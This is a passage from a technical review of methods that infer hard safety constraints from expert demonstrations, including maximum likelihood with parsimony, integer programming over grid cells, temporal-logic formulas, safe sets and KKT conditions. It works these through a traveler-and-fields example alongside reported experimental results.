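Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on five simulated robots. They trained a policy with the learned constraint and counted how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode violated the true constraint. The table gives averages over ten runs, together with the results for the exact reward.

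| Robot | Exact reward | Network trained on values | Network trained on values and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant with limited joint rotation | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper with a limited foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Cheetah with a limit on position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

When the reward network was trained only on reward values, violations were roughly two to six times as frequent as with the exact reward. Training it on the reward's gradients as well reduced violations on every robot. They fell close to the exact-reward level for the cheetah and for the ant with a speed limit, but remained more than four times that level for the ant with limited joint rotation. Results varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that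 their method can remain effective with a learned reward if its gradients are also accurate. The gradients used in training came from the true reward function, which a learner watching a person does not have.

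## What does preferring the smallest set of constraints settle?

Even a learner who knows the traveler's rewards can't tell whether field Y is open. When several sets of constraints explain the behavior, constraint inference methods usually return the smallest. Yue and colleagues treat finding this set as the aim of the whole field and credit the idea to Scobee and Sastry, who needed a preference like this because the statistical method they started from forbids nearly everything.

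### Why maximum likelihood forbids too much

Scobee and Sastry look for the set of constraints C that is most probable given the demonstrations. They assume a uniform prior, meaning that every set is equally probable beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the most probable set is then the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Their expert follows the exponential model of a noisy expert in an environment without randomness. If no demonstration ξ₁, …, ξ_N breaks a constraint in C, then

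P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + ⋯ + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N,

where R(ξ) is the reward of a trajectory and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over all the trajectories that C permits. If any demonstration breaks a constraint in C, the probability is zero.

The numerator doesn't depend on C, so a constraint can raise the probability only by lowering Z(C), which it does by removing trajectories that the noisy expert would otherwise sometimes take. The fraction by which Z falls is the probability that an unconstrained expert would take one of the removed trajectories. So the best C removes as much of this probability as possible without removing a demonstration.

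For the traveler, Z is e² + e + 1, or about 11.1, with no constraints. Forbidding field X removes route A and 67% of Z. Forbidding field Y removes route C and another 9%. Since the traveler always takes B, neither prohibition conflicts with a demonstration, and forbidding both fields maximizes the likelihood. Ten trips along B have a probability of 1 if both fields are forbidden and 0.044 if only field X is.

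In any environment, forbidding something the expert never did can raise the probability of the demonstrations but can't lower it. Scobee and Sastry point out that if every set of state-action pairs is a candidate, the optimal choice is always to forbid every pair missing from the demonstrations.

The uniform prior contributes to this result, although it sounds neutral. With n possible constraints there are 2ⁿ sets, and treating them all as equally probable gives each constraint an independent 50% chance of being in the set. Before seeing any behavior, a learner with this prior and 92 possible constraints expects 46 of them to apply, and assigns a probability of about 3 in 10²³ to three or fewer applying.

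### Adding one constraint at a time

A designer could avoid the problem by supplying a short list of plausible constraints, or by subtracting a penalty for the size of the set. Scobee and Sastry mention both options but choose a third, which is to build the set one constraint at a time and stop early. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action wherever the agent takes it, or a single feature. A feature is a property of state-action pairs that the designer has listed in advance, such as "crosses water". The algorithm repeats three steps:

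1. For each candidate, calculate how many of the trajectories that the noisy expert would take under the current constraints would ever run into it.
2. Discard the candidates that some demonstration violates, and pick the one that removes the largest share of trajectories.
3. Check how much closer the predictions come to the demonstrations with this candidate added. If the improvement is no larger than a threshold, stop without adding it. Otherwise add it and start again.

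The first step counts each trajectory once, even if it enters the same state five times, because forbidding the state removes the trajectory only once. The second step is so strict about the demonstrations that a single recorded trip along route A would permanently rule out a constraint on X.

The third step measures the fit by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average over the demonstrations of ln(observed frequency / predicted probability). It is zero when predictions and observations agree. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the probability of the whole dataset, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate even if the fit to each one stays the same. For a traveler who always takes B, the divergence is ln(1 / predicted probability of B).

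| Forbidden fields | Predicted chance of B | KL divergence | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 1.408 | |
| X | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.09 |
| X and Y | 100% | 0 | 0.313 |

The algorithm considers X first, because the noisy traveler would take route A most often. Adding Y then improves the fit by 0.313. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids Y as well, but with a threshold of 0.5, it forbids only X. The trips and the rewards are the same in both cases, so the threshold determines whether the algorithm leaves Y open.

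Choosing the best combination of constraints is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which has no known efficient exact solution. Scobee and Sastry therefore choose constraints step by step, and they prove that i constraints chosen this way remove at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best i constraints could remove. That minimum fraction is 100% for one constraint, 75% for two and about 70% for three, and it falls toward 63% as i grows.

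The algorithm doesn't always return the smallest sufficient set of constraints. Suppose an unconstrained traveler would take five routes with probabilities of 0.18, 0.22, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, but every recorded trip follows the fifth. A wood lies across the first and second routes, a marsh across the third and fourth, and a hill across the second and third. The algorithm forbids the hill first, which removes 0.44 of the probability. Forbidding the wood or the marsh next removes only another 0.18, for a total of 0.62, whereas forbidding the wood and the marsh without the hill would have removed 0.80. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids all three, although the wood and the marsh alone explain the trips equally well. With a threshold of 0.5, it stops after the hill because the second constraint would improve the fit by only 0.39, even though the third would then improve it by 0.64.

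The bound measures only how much unobserved behavior the inferred constraints remove, so it also doesn't show whether those constraints are real. Forbidding everything the expert didn't do would remove all of that behavior.

### Early experiments

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on one artificial task and one task recorded from people. In the artificial task, an agent on a 9-by-9 grid moves one cell at a time in any of eight directions, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and prefers short paths. The 81 states, 8 actions and 3 features gave 92 candidate constraints, which can be combined into about 5 × 10²⁷ sets. The true constraints included states, an action and a feature. Given 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds and no false ones.

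It missed one true constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom right corner would rarely make that move even without the ban, so the ban wasn't needed to explain why the move was absent from the demonstrations. The same applies to field Y if the threshold is 0.5.

On average over ten sets of demonstrations, lowering the threshold produced more false constraints, and adding demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the data very closely even though many of the inferred constraints were false. So a good fit in the demonstrations' original environment is poor evidence that the constraints are correct.

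In the second test, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and considered only constraints on squares. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle but marked only some of the squares it covered, because forbidding those already made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold might have marked the rest of the obstacle, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added more false squares. The test shows that the method can find a large obstacle from real human movement, but one room and one obstacle aren't enough to measure how often it would mark false constraints elsewhere.

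### How much evidence overrides the preference?

The threshold resembles a prior belief that constraints are rare, but it requires stronger evidence as the number of demonstrations grows. A constraint that reduces the divergence by Δ makes N demonstrations e^(NΔ) times as probable. With a threshold of 0.1, a constraint must therefore make ten demonstrations more than 2.7 times as probable, or a thousand demonstrations more than 10⁴³ times as probable.

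With a real prior, the amount of evidence needed to add a constraint stays fixed, so enough data can supply it. Suppose the learner believes that each field independently has a 1% chance of being forbidden. The prior odds against a ban on Y are then 99 to 1. If X is forbidden and Y is open, the noisy traveler takes route C on 27% of trips, so each trip along B favors a ban on Y by a factor of 1/0.73, or 1.37. After 15 such trips, a ban on both fields is more probable than a ban on X alone.

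The result of that calculation depends on how noisy the traveler's choices are. The table shows the results for travelers who choose each route with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a larger β means fewer mistakes.

| β | Chance of route C if only X is forbidden | Improvement from forbidding Y | Trips needed to outweigh the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.313 | 15 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.127 | 37 |
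| 3 | 4.7% | 0.049 | 95 |
| Infinite (always optimal) | 0% | 0 | never |

At a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm forbids Y in the first two rows but not in the last two. Scobee and Sastry leave β out of their formulas because they assume the scale of the reward already accounts for it. Tripling the rewards doesn't change an optimal traveler's choices, but here it changes the conclusion about field Y. A learner who uses this method has to know both the reward and how strongly the expert responds to it.

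If the expert never makes mistakes, as in the last row, the odds that Y is open stay at 99 to 1, no matter how many trips the learner sees. The answer then comes entirely from the preference for few constraints.

### Putting a price on size

Scobee and Sastry decided against an explicit penalty on size because the number of sets to compare grows exponentially. In their survey, Liu and colleagues nevertheless write the objective of the method with such a penalty. They choose C to maximize

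ln p(C) − α|C|,

where p(C) is the probability that an unconstrained expert would take one of the trajectories that C removes, |C| is the size of the set, and α is a number that the researcher picks. For the traveler, forbidding X scores −0.41 − α and forbidding both fields scores −0.28 − 2α. Both fields are forbidden if α is below about 0.13, and only X if it is higher. The choice of α thus does the same work as the choice of threshold.

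Taken literally, this formula always selects at least one constraint if any candidate is consistent with the demonstrations. An empty set removes nothing, so its score includes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Any consistent candidate therefore scores better, however heavily the formula penalizes extra constraints. If the traveler always took route A, which has the highest reward, the formula would still forbid field Y. The original algorithm with a threshold of 0.1 would forbid nothing, because banning Y would improve the fit by only 0.094.

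Counting constraints doesn't work when states and actions vary continuously, since there are infinitely many of them. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network to give each state-action pair a value between 0, for forbidden, and 1, for allowed. The value of a trajectory is the product of the values along it. To keep the network from forbidding too much, they subtract

δ × Σ |1 − value of the trajectory|,

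summed over the demonstrations and over trajectories from the policy they are currently training. They used a weight δ of 0.5 or 0.6, and write that this term encourages the network to choose "the smallest number of constraints that best explain the expert data".

However, the term applies only to trajectories that the expert or the current policy takes, so it does not measure the number of constraints. Once the policy has learned to stay out of both fields, all the trajectories in the sum follow route B and have a value of about 1, so the penalty is close to zero. It is also close to zero if the network forbids only X.

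The penalty has an effect while the policy still takes route C, but it may be too weak. Suppose the network has already forbidden X and gives route C the value z. The noisy traveler then takes C with probability z/(e + z). Increasing z lowers the average log-likelihood at a rate of 1/(e + z) and changes the penalty term, averaged over sampled trips, in the opposite direction at a rate of at most δz/(e + z). Since δ is below 1 and z is no larger than 1, the first effect is always stronger, and training pushes z toward zero. In this example, the penalty slows the ban on Y but can't prevent it. If the policy has no noise, it never takes route C, and neither effect occurs. The final value of z then depends on how the network was initialized and how it generalizes from other places.

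Anwar and colleagues checked whether their learned constraints were too broad. They trained on a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of part of its space, then applied the learned constraint to a point-shaped robot with a different task and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. They did the same with two simpler methods for comparison. On the new robots, agents that obeyed the simpler methods' constraints broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored constraints altogether. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these constraints forbade too many states and actions. With the constraint from their own method, the new robots performed as well as experts.

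One of the simpler methods had done just as well on the original robot, so its excess constraints had not shown there. The experiment doesn't establish what made the difference, because Anwar and colleagues tested removing two other parts of their method, but not the term that discourages constraints.

### What counts as one constraint?

The smallest set also depends on which constraints the learner can express. Suppose the designer adds "crosses a field" to the candidate features for the traveler. A ban on this feature removes both route A and route C, and it counts as one constraint, just like a ban on X. The algorithm therefore picks it first, reduces the divergence from 1.408 to zero in one step, and reaches the broader conclusion that all fields are forbidden, even though nothing about the traveler has changed. A threshold of 0.5, which previously left Y open, now makes no difference.

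Rules about time and order show how the number of constraints can depend on the language used to express them. For example, a robot might have to stay out of blue regions until it has visited a green one. A list of forbidden states can't express this rule unless each state also records whether the robot has visited green. The list must then include every blue state in which the robot hasn't yet visited green, which could mean hundreds of separate constraints. In temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", the same rule is a single short formula.

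*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) infers constraints in this language. It represents a formula as a tree whose leaves are comparisons, such as "the distance to blue is more than 0.25", and whose other nodes are operators. The method alternates between training a policy to maximize reward under the current formula and searching for a formula that earlier policies violate but no demonstration does. The search mutates and recombines formulas, and it subtracts a penalty proportional to (number of nodes − 2)² from each one's score, so a small constraint here is one with few nodes.

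The blue-until-green rule has three nodes: "until" and two comparisons. A permanent ban on a single grid cell has eight: "always", four comparisons to say that the robot is to the left of the cell, to the right, above or below, and three uses of "or" to join them. The ban is therefore larger than the blue-until-green rule when size is measured in nodes, even though it is the smallest possible constraint by number of forbidden states and the rule about blue may forbid a great many.

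Even in one language, formulas of the same size can allow different behavior. In one of the navigation tasks in *ILCL*, the true rule was to always avoid red, and to avoid blue until reaching green. The inferred formula placed "always avoid red" inside the "until" clause. Both versions have six nodes, so the size penalty is the same for both. If their distance thresholds were equal, they would allow the same trips except those that start in a green region, where the inferred version does not prohibit red. Cho and colleagues checked trajectories that obeyed an inferred formula and found that 1.3% broke the true rule in this task. In a second task, which required visits to red, green and blue in that order, 18.5% did.

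Cho and colleagues also made the search easier by building the starting formulas from selected measurements of the robot's state and giving every method in the comparison the features that appear in the true constraints. A learner watching an unfamiliar expert would not know which features those are.

Other research on temporal logic measures a formula's size by the depth of its tree. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (2024) finds the best formula for a given depth and tries successive depths to obtain a minimal one. A chain of four nodes has a depth of four, while a fully branched tree of seven nodes has a depth of three, so depth and node count can rank the same two formulas in opposite orders.

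*Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) traces the interest in concise formulas to Occam's razor and explains that small formulas are easier to understand. This is a good reason for an engineer to want a short formula, but it isn't evidence that the expert follows it. The problem in that paper also includes examples of both desirable and undesirable behavior. Demonstrations contain only desirable behavior, and the shortest formula that permits all of them is one that permits everything. A learner of constraints needs the reward to determine which alternatives an unconstrained expert would have preferred.

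### Forbidding too much or too little

Kim and colleagues argue that learning from a single task still tends to forbid everything the expert did not do, including safe behavior, and they name Scobee and Sastry's method among those with this problem. They attribute it to the common practice of training policies with an entropy bonus, which gives every reachable state some chance of being visited. A learner that looks for differences between this policy and the expert can then improve its score by forbidding each state the expert did not visit.

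The same mechanism led maximum likelihood to forbid field Y. The criticism is correct for the likelihood with a uniform prior, but the thresholded algorithm can make the opposite mistake and forbid too little, as it did with the diagonal move on the grid. Whether the algorithm forbids too much or too little depends on the threshold, the noise and the list of candidates.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a simulated maze, where a robot can pass through walls but incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside one. The learner has to infer the walls from an expert's paths. A neural network trained on one of ten tasks inferred walls that don't exist, and these would have blocked the way in more than half of the tasks. Training didn't penalize the network for inferring more walls, so the experiment doesn't test whether a preference for few constraints would have helped.

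In simpler tests, Kim and colleagues did recover the true constraint from a single task. One robot had a speed limit, and the learner could choose only among linear functions of its velocity. Another had to stay on one side of a line, and the learner could choose only among linear functions of its position. With so few candidates, the learner could hardly pick a constraint that forbade everything unvisited. But the researchers had supplied most of the answer by choosing the relevant feature for each robot and making the constraint linear.

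A learner also has to consider which mistake would do more harm. Preferring the smallest set isn't a cautious default, even though its usual purpose is to learn safety rules, because the smallest set that explains the expert allows more than any larger set containing it. If route B closes, forbidding only field X sends a planner across field Y, which may really be forbidden, while forbidding both fields leaves it no route. Kim and colleagues describe a more cautious method by Lindner and colleagues, which treats any unseen behavior as unsafe and allows only mixtures of the demonstrated trajectories. The method doesn't require a known reward, but Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted this way may perform very poorly on a new task.

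Some methods rely more on the reward and less on counting. Zhang and colleagues learn a model of the robot's movement from the demonstrations, use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treat these as examples of violations. In the traveler's case, route A would be such an example and route C would not, so this method, like the advantage test, gives no reason to forbid Y. A neural network trained on the examples still assigns Y a value, which depends on how the network generalizes.

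### One field, two explanations

All of these methods use parsimony to choose among sets of constraints. This determines where the expert's behavior needs an explanation, but it can't distinguish a penalty on field X from a ban on it. Each applies to one field, so each adds one to the number of constraints.

Scobee and Sastry motivate hard constraints partly by arguing that a simple reward with a set of hard constraints often represents behavior more succinctly than a reward function alone. This is persuasive when the alternative is a table that assigns a separate reward to every state, but much less so when it is the same simple reward with a penalty on the constrained states, which is almost as short.

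Other researchers have used penalties in closely related methods. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) assumes that an agent incurs a penalty each time it violates a constraint. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to learn a penalty for each transition. Some of its experiments compare how well the two methods recover hard constraints from the demonstrations of an expert who followed them. Whether a learner reports a hard constraint or a penalty therefore depends on which of the two its method can express.

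Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can express only prohibitions, so it never compares a ban on X with a penalty on X. If the traveler incurs a penalty of 5 for entering X and Y is open, the divergence for a record of trips along B is 0.327. Replacing the penalty with a ban lowers the divergence by about 0.013, to 0.313. That improvement is far below the threshold of 0.1 that they used in their experiments, so under the algorithm's stopping rule the ban would not be worth adding. The same is true for any penalty above about 3. A long enough record could still distinguish a known penalty of 5 from a ban if the noise model is right.

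## What does assuming that every constraint is hard settle?

A learner can't tell whether field X is banned or penalized just by preferring few constraints. Chou and colleagues assume from the start that anything unknown that keeps the expert out of a place is a hard constraint. Under this assumption, a learner can deduce quite a lot about where the constraint lies.

Suppose the expert's trajectory earns the most reward of all those that obey the constraints, and the learner knows the task reward and which movements are physically possible. Any other possible trajectory between the same start and goal that would have earned more reward must then break a constraint the learner doesn't know about, because otherwise the expert's trajectory would not be the best. For the traveler, route A has a reward of 2 and the observed route B has a reward of 1, so something on route A is forbidden.

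Like the advantage test, this argument relies on reward that the expert passed up, so it gives no information about routes that earn no more reward than B. But it compares whole trajectories, so the learner doesn't have to know what the expert would do in a place it never visits. The advantage test shows that an action must carry some cost. This argument reaches the stronger conclusion that a place is forbidden, but only because it assumes that every constraint is hard.

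Chou and colleagues motivate the assumption with the example of an autonomous car, which must never collide with anything and should not weigh collisions against other goals. That is a good reason to give the car hard constraints, but it isn't evidence that the drivers in the recordings treated everything they avoided as a hard constraint.

### From better trajectories to forbidden cells

A robot that moves continuously usually has infinitely many trajectories with a higher reward than the demonstration, so Chou and colleagues sample from this set using a technique called hit-and-run. It starts from one trajectory in the set, picks a random direction in which to change it, moves a random distance in that direction without leaving the set, and repeats. In the long run, the samples cover the set evenly. The calculation is easiest when the robot's movement is linear and the objective is quadratic,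 because the set is then an ellipsoid and a quadratic equation gives the points where a line leaves it. Other cases need a search along the line, and the samples take longer to spread out if the set is not convex. Kim and colleagues, discussing a later version of the method, object that it is hard to sample evenly in problems with many dimensions.

The next step divides the space into cells. Let O(z) be 1 if cell z is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. An integer program, which is a set of conditions on variables that must be whole numbers, then looks for values that satisfy

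Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells on each demonstration,

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells on each higher-reward trajectory.

The first condition holds because the expert obeys the constraints. The second requires every trajectory that the expert should have preferred to pass through at least one forbidden cell.

Suppose route A crosses two cells of the field, X1 and X2. A trip on route B gives the condition O(X1) + O(X2) ≥ 1, so at least one of the cells is forbidden. Suppose also that the traveler crosses X1 on some trips to the town that start at a farm. Then O(X1) = 0, so O(X2) must be 1, and the learner has identified X2 as forbidden although no demonstration goes near it. Field Y appears in neither condition, because route C has a lower reward than B, so the program has some solutions with Y allowed and others with Y forbidden.

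A long trajectory that must break a constraint rules out few of the possible constraint sets. If a ten-step trajectory starts and ends in allowed cells and passes through eight others, it rules out only the sets in which all eight are allowed, which is one set in 256. If a trajectory differs from the demonstration in a single cell, that cell must be forbidden, which rules out half of all sets. Chou and colleagues therefore change short stretches of a demonstration and leave the rest unchanged.

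### Which forbidden cells can the learner be sure of?

A solution to the program is only one set that fits, and there may be others. To find the cells that are forbidden in every solution, Chou and colleagues take each cell in turn, add the condition that it is allowed, and check whether the program still has a solution. If there is none, they call the cell "guaranteed unsafe". In the example, neither cell is guaranteed unsafe before the trip from the farm, but X2 is afterward.

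They show the effect on a 5-by-5 grid in which a U-shaped group of cells is forbidden and the expert takes the shortest permitted path. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, or about 34 million. The table shows how many remain afterward.

| Number of demonstrations | Using only the demonstrated cells | Also using shorter paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
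| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The three sets that remain at the end disagree about two cells. No task on this grid has a shorter path that passes through only one of them, so the learner can never determine which is forbidden. The same ambiguity arose with X1 and X2 after the first trip, but here no trip from a farm can resolve it.

The test shows how much more a learner can infer by assuming that every constraint is hard than from a record of where the expert went alone. It also shows that the learner can still fail to identify part of a hard constraint, even when the expert is perfect and the learner considers every shorter path.

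In larger spaces, if the expert can move at most a distance Δx in one step, every state the learner can prove is forbidden lies within Δx of the edge of the forbidden set. To prove that one state on a trajectory is forbidden, the learner must know that all the other states on it are allowed. These include the states just before and after it, which are at most Δx away. For example, if the expert covers at most a meter per step, the learner can prove that points near the edge of a pond are forbidden, but not a point five meters in. As the steps get shorter, the provable region shrinks toward the edge.

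The expert's objective can further limit what the assumption settles. When the expert minimizes distance, a straight stretch of a demonstration has no shorter alternative, so it reveals nothing about the constraints. Similarly, in one of Chou and colleagues' experiments, the cells guaranteed to be unsafe could not include the parts of an obstacle beside its long straight edges, because no shorter path enters the obstacle there in only one state.

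The guarantee also depends on how the learner divides up space and time. For continuous movement, Chou and colleagues prove that the guaranteed cells are truly forbidden if no cell is partly allowed and partly forbidden, and if the recorded points of each sampled trajectory include one in every cell it crosses. Without the second condition, a trajectory might cut through a forbidden cell between two recorded points, and the program would mark an allowed cell as forbidden instead. The error can extend as far as the robot can travel during the sampled stretch. Their experiments did not enforce the second condition, and the program marked some allowed areas as forbidden in a test with a simple model of a car.

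To learn about the interior of a forbidden region, the learner has to assume something about its shape. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with a formula, such as a box whose edges the learner must find. If two opposite corners of a field are forbidden, and the forbidden region is a single rectangle with sides parallel to the field's, then the whole field is forbidden. With an assumption like this, the learner can classify a place as forbidden, allowed or undecided even if no trajectory passes through it.

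With several boxes, the guarantee requires an upper limit on their number. Chou and colleagues point out that this limit cannot be learned from the data, because part of the constraint may never have affected any demonstration. Setting a high limit keeps the conclusions correct but leaves more places undecided.

The choice of features can make the problem very easy. In the 2018 paper, a vehicle had to avoid slopes steeper than 0.05. Chou and colleagues gave the program the slope at each point as the only relevant feature, so it didn't have to discover that slope mattered. From one trajectory, it recovered the limit exactly, on a scale with divisions of 0.005.

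### Experts who are only nearly optimal

If the traveler sometimes takes a slower route by mistake, a faster route may be permitted. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the demonstration is at most a fraction δ worse than the best permitted trajectory. If the demonstration takes 110 minutes and δ is 10%, the best permitted trip takes at least 100 minutes, so any trip under 100 minutes must break a constraint. The learner ignores trips between 100 and 110 minutes because they may be permitted, and a large δ may leave it little to learn from.

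Chou and colleagues also describe a less strict version, which gives each alternative a probability of being forbidden and each cell a value between 0 and 1. In a driving simulator, people steered a car around a box and between trees. The researchers treated a path as certainly forbidden if it was less than 90% as long as the recorded one. For longer paths, they lowered the probability steadily, to zero at the recorded length. The learned map had a higher error than in any of their other experiments. They had expected this because some of the labels could be wrong.

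The allowance δ covers mistakes in pursuing the known reward. An expert who avoids a field because of a penalty may make no mistakes and still earn far less than the best permitted reward, so a small δ doesn't stop the learner from wrongly concluding that the field is forbidden.

### A safe set without the reward

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs neither a known reward nor an optimal expert. The method starts from several demonstrated policies, which may pursue different unknown rewards, and assumes only that they all obey the same constraints. These can be hard constraints or budget constraints.

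Lindner and colleagues describe each policy π by f(π), the expected discounted total of each of a list of features, and assume that every cost is a weighted sum of those features. In a finite environment this assumption loses nothing, because the features can be the visits to each state-action pair. The certified safe set S then contains every policy whose feature totals are an average of the demonstrated ones:

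f(π) = w₁ f(π₁) + ⋯ + w_k f(π_k), with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Every policy in S is safe because its cost is the same weighted average of the demonstrated policies' costs, and an average of numbers that are at most d is also at most d. The method constructs new cost functions and limits from S, so an ordinary algorithm for constrained problems can look for the best policy in S for any new reward.

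If the only demonstrated policy is always to take route B, S contains only that policy. If another traveler always takes route C, S also contains every way of dividing trips between B and C. Route A is outside S in both cases. The method doesn't test whether A would have earned more reward, so it provides no evidence that A is forbidden. It leaves A out only because the demonstrations don't show that A is safe. An agent that stays within S still behaves as if everything outside S were forbidden.

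Kim and colleagues object that the learner can only replay what experts have already done. This objection is strongest when the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, because such a reward reaches its maximum over S at a corner, and every corner of S is a demonstrated policy. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best demonstrated policy gives the same result in this case.

Two of their theorems are relevant to the objection, although they do not answer it directly. One shows that for any policy outside S, some rewards and constraints make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. Any method that certifies a policy outside S must therefore assume more. Kim and colleagues assume more by taking the reward and a family of candidate constraints as given.

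The other theorem shows that with enough demonstrations, the best policy in S is very likely to be as good as the best safe policy. If the experts are exactly optimal and the true safe set has ten corners, 459 demonstrations are enough to make this at least 90% likely. But the theorem assumes that future rewards come from the same distribution as the experts' rewards, so it doesn't cover a new kind of task.

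In a driving experiment, Lindner and colleagues demonstrated only left and right turns at a simulated intersection, then rewarded the agent for going straight. The agent drove safely and earned much more reward than one that copied the best demonstrated policy. This is possible because different policies can have the same feature totals, so a short list of features lets S include behavior that nobody demonstrated. The guarantee fails, however, if the list omits anything the constraints depend on. The agent needed about 200 demonstrations to do well in these driving tests. When its search found no policy in S, it fell back on stopping before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward.

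The guarantee would survive if the traveler avoided X only because of a penalty, since it makes no claim about X.

### Generating the alternatives with a learned model

Zhang and colleagues apply the inference from the 2018 paper to alternatives that they generate with a learned model of the robot's movement. A separate neural network represents the constraint.

The method takes many 24-step stretches of the demonstrations and makes 64 copies of each, with random changes to the actions. It predicts the outcome of each copy and compares the reward with the reward predicted for the expert's own actions. Both rewards include an estimate of what the robot would earn after the 24 steps, because a robot could gain speed during those steps by throwing itself forward and then fall over. If a changed copy earns more, the method labels it infeasible and trains the constraint network to give its states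 a positive average value, where positive means forbidden.

A short proof justifies the label. If the changed stretch obeyed every constraint, the robot could follow it and then continue as well as the constraints allow, which would give a permitted trajectory better than the expert's. That is impossible if the expert is globally optimal, as the proof assumes. The proof also requires exact predictions and an exact estimate of future reward. Zhang and colleagues do not expect these assumptions to hold exactly, so they tested how often the label was right. The table shows the percentage of selected alternatives that broke the true constraint at some point. It also compares the violations per 1,000 steps with the exact reward to those for ICSDICE, their main comparison method, which also learns from 200,000 steps taken by policies that may violate the constraint.

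| Robot | Selected alternatives that broke the constraint | Violations with ICSDICE | Violations with Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 100% | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant with limited joint rotation | 100% | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper with a limited foot angle | 92% | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Cheetah with a limit on position | 95% | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 100% | 170.1 | 74.3 |

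The ICSDICE results varied widely between runs. Violations decreased on all five robots, and the task reward also rose on two. The constraint network never used the 200,000 extra steps, but the robots' final training did, after the learned constraint had filtered out the steps that looked unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the learned forbidden region with the true one in four simulated mazes. They divided the area where the two regions overlapped by the total area they covered, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE averaged 0.43. Both methods marked 15% of the maze as forbidden, so the comparison measures how well they located the region but not how well they could judge its size.

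Trained only on the labeled alternatives, the constraint network ranked states well but set the boundary too strictly, rejecting every step in the comparison data on all five robots. When it trained only on optimality conditions for the demonstrations, it permitted too many steps on four of the five. Training on both came closest, on average, to the true proportion of permitted steps.

In all these tests, the expert followed a hard constraint that the researchers had built into the task. The first column of results therefore shows how reliably the method finds violations when the assumption is true, but not how often an expert's reluctance reflects a hard constraint.

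### The multiplier in the optimality conditions

The optimality conditions that Zhang and colleagues use, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions, show why. In this setting, c(x, u) is a number that is positive when state x and action u break the constraint, and zero or negative when they don't. An expert with a hard constraint maximizes the total reward subject to c ≤ 0 at every step and to the laws of motion. Under mild technical conditions, the best trajectory then satisfies

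c ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0 at every step,

and small changes to the trajectory have no first-order effect on

Σ (−r + λc) + terms for the laws of motion.

Here λ is the multiplier for the constraint at each step. If an expert with no constraint maximizes the total of r − λc with the same values of λ, small changes to its best trajectory have no first-order effect on that total. The constrained expert's trajectory satisfies the same condition, because λ multiplies c just as a penalty weight would.

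Only the conditions on c can still separate the two experts, but the learner doesn't know c. Adding a constant to c doesn't change its slope or how the expression responds to small changes, so the learner can often shift c until it equals zero where the expert stopped.

For example, suppose a driver chooses a speed v, in km/h, and gets a reward of 3v − v²/100. Without any restriction, the best speed is 150 km/h. The table gives the best speed for four drivers.

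| What restrains the driver | Best speed |
|---|---|
| A hard limit of 100 | 100 |
| A charge of 1 for every km/h | 100 |
| A fine of 5 for every km/h above 100 | 100 |
| A fine of 0.5 for every km/h above 100 | 125 |

At a speed of 100, the reward still rises by 1 for each additional km/h, so the KKT conditions hold for the first driver with c = v − 100 and λ = 1. The second and third drivers choose the same speed, so the same c and λ fit them too. The multiplier λ is the reward a driver gives up per km/h by staying at 100, not the size of the fine, which could be any number from 1 up.

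A good fit to these conditions therefore doesn't show that the constraint is hard, because the algorithm's designers assumed that when they wrote c ≤ 0. In Zhang and colleagues' neural version, even the multiplier comes from a formula instead of being estimated. The formula computes it from the constraint network's output, with a maximum of 100, and it equals 50 wherever the network places the boundary, however much the expert gave up there.

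We can still learn a lot from the conditions about where a limit lies. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the form of the constraint and left only one number unknown, they could estimate that number from a single trajectory. For a cheetah that had to stay above a position of −3, the estimate was −2.98. For an ant with the same limit, it was −2.05, and they link this larger error to demonstrations that satisfied the conditions less well.

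### If the expert was trading off a penalty

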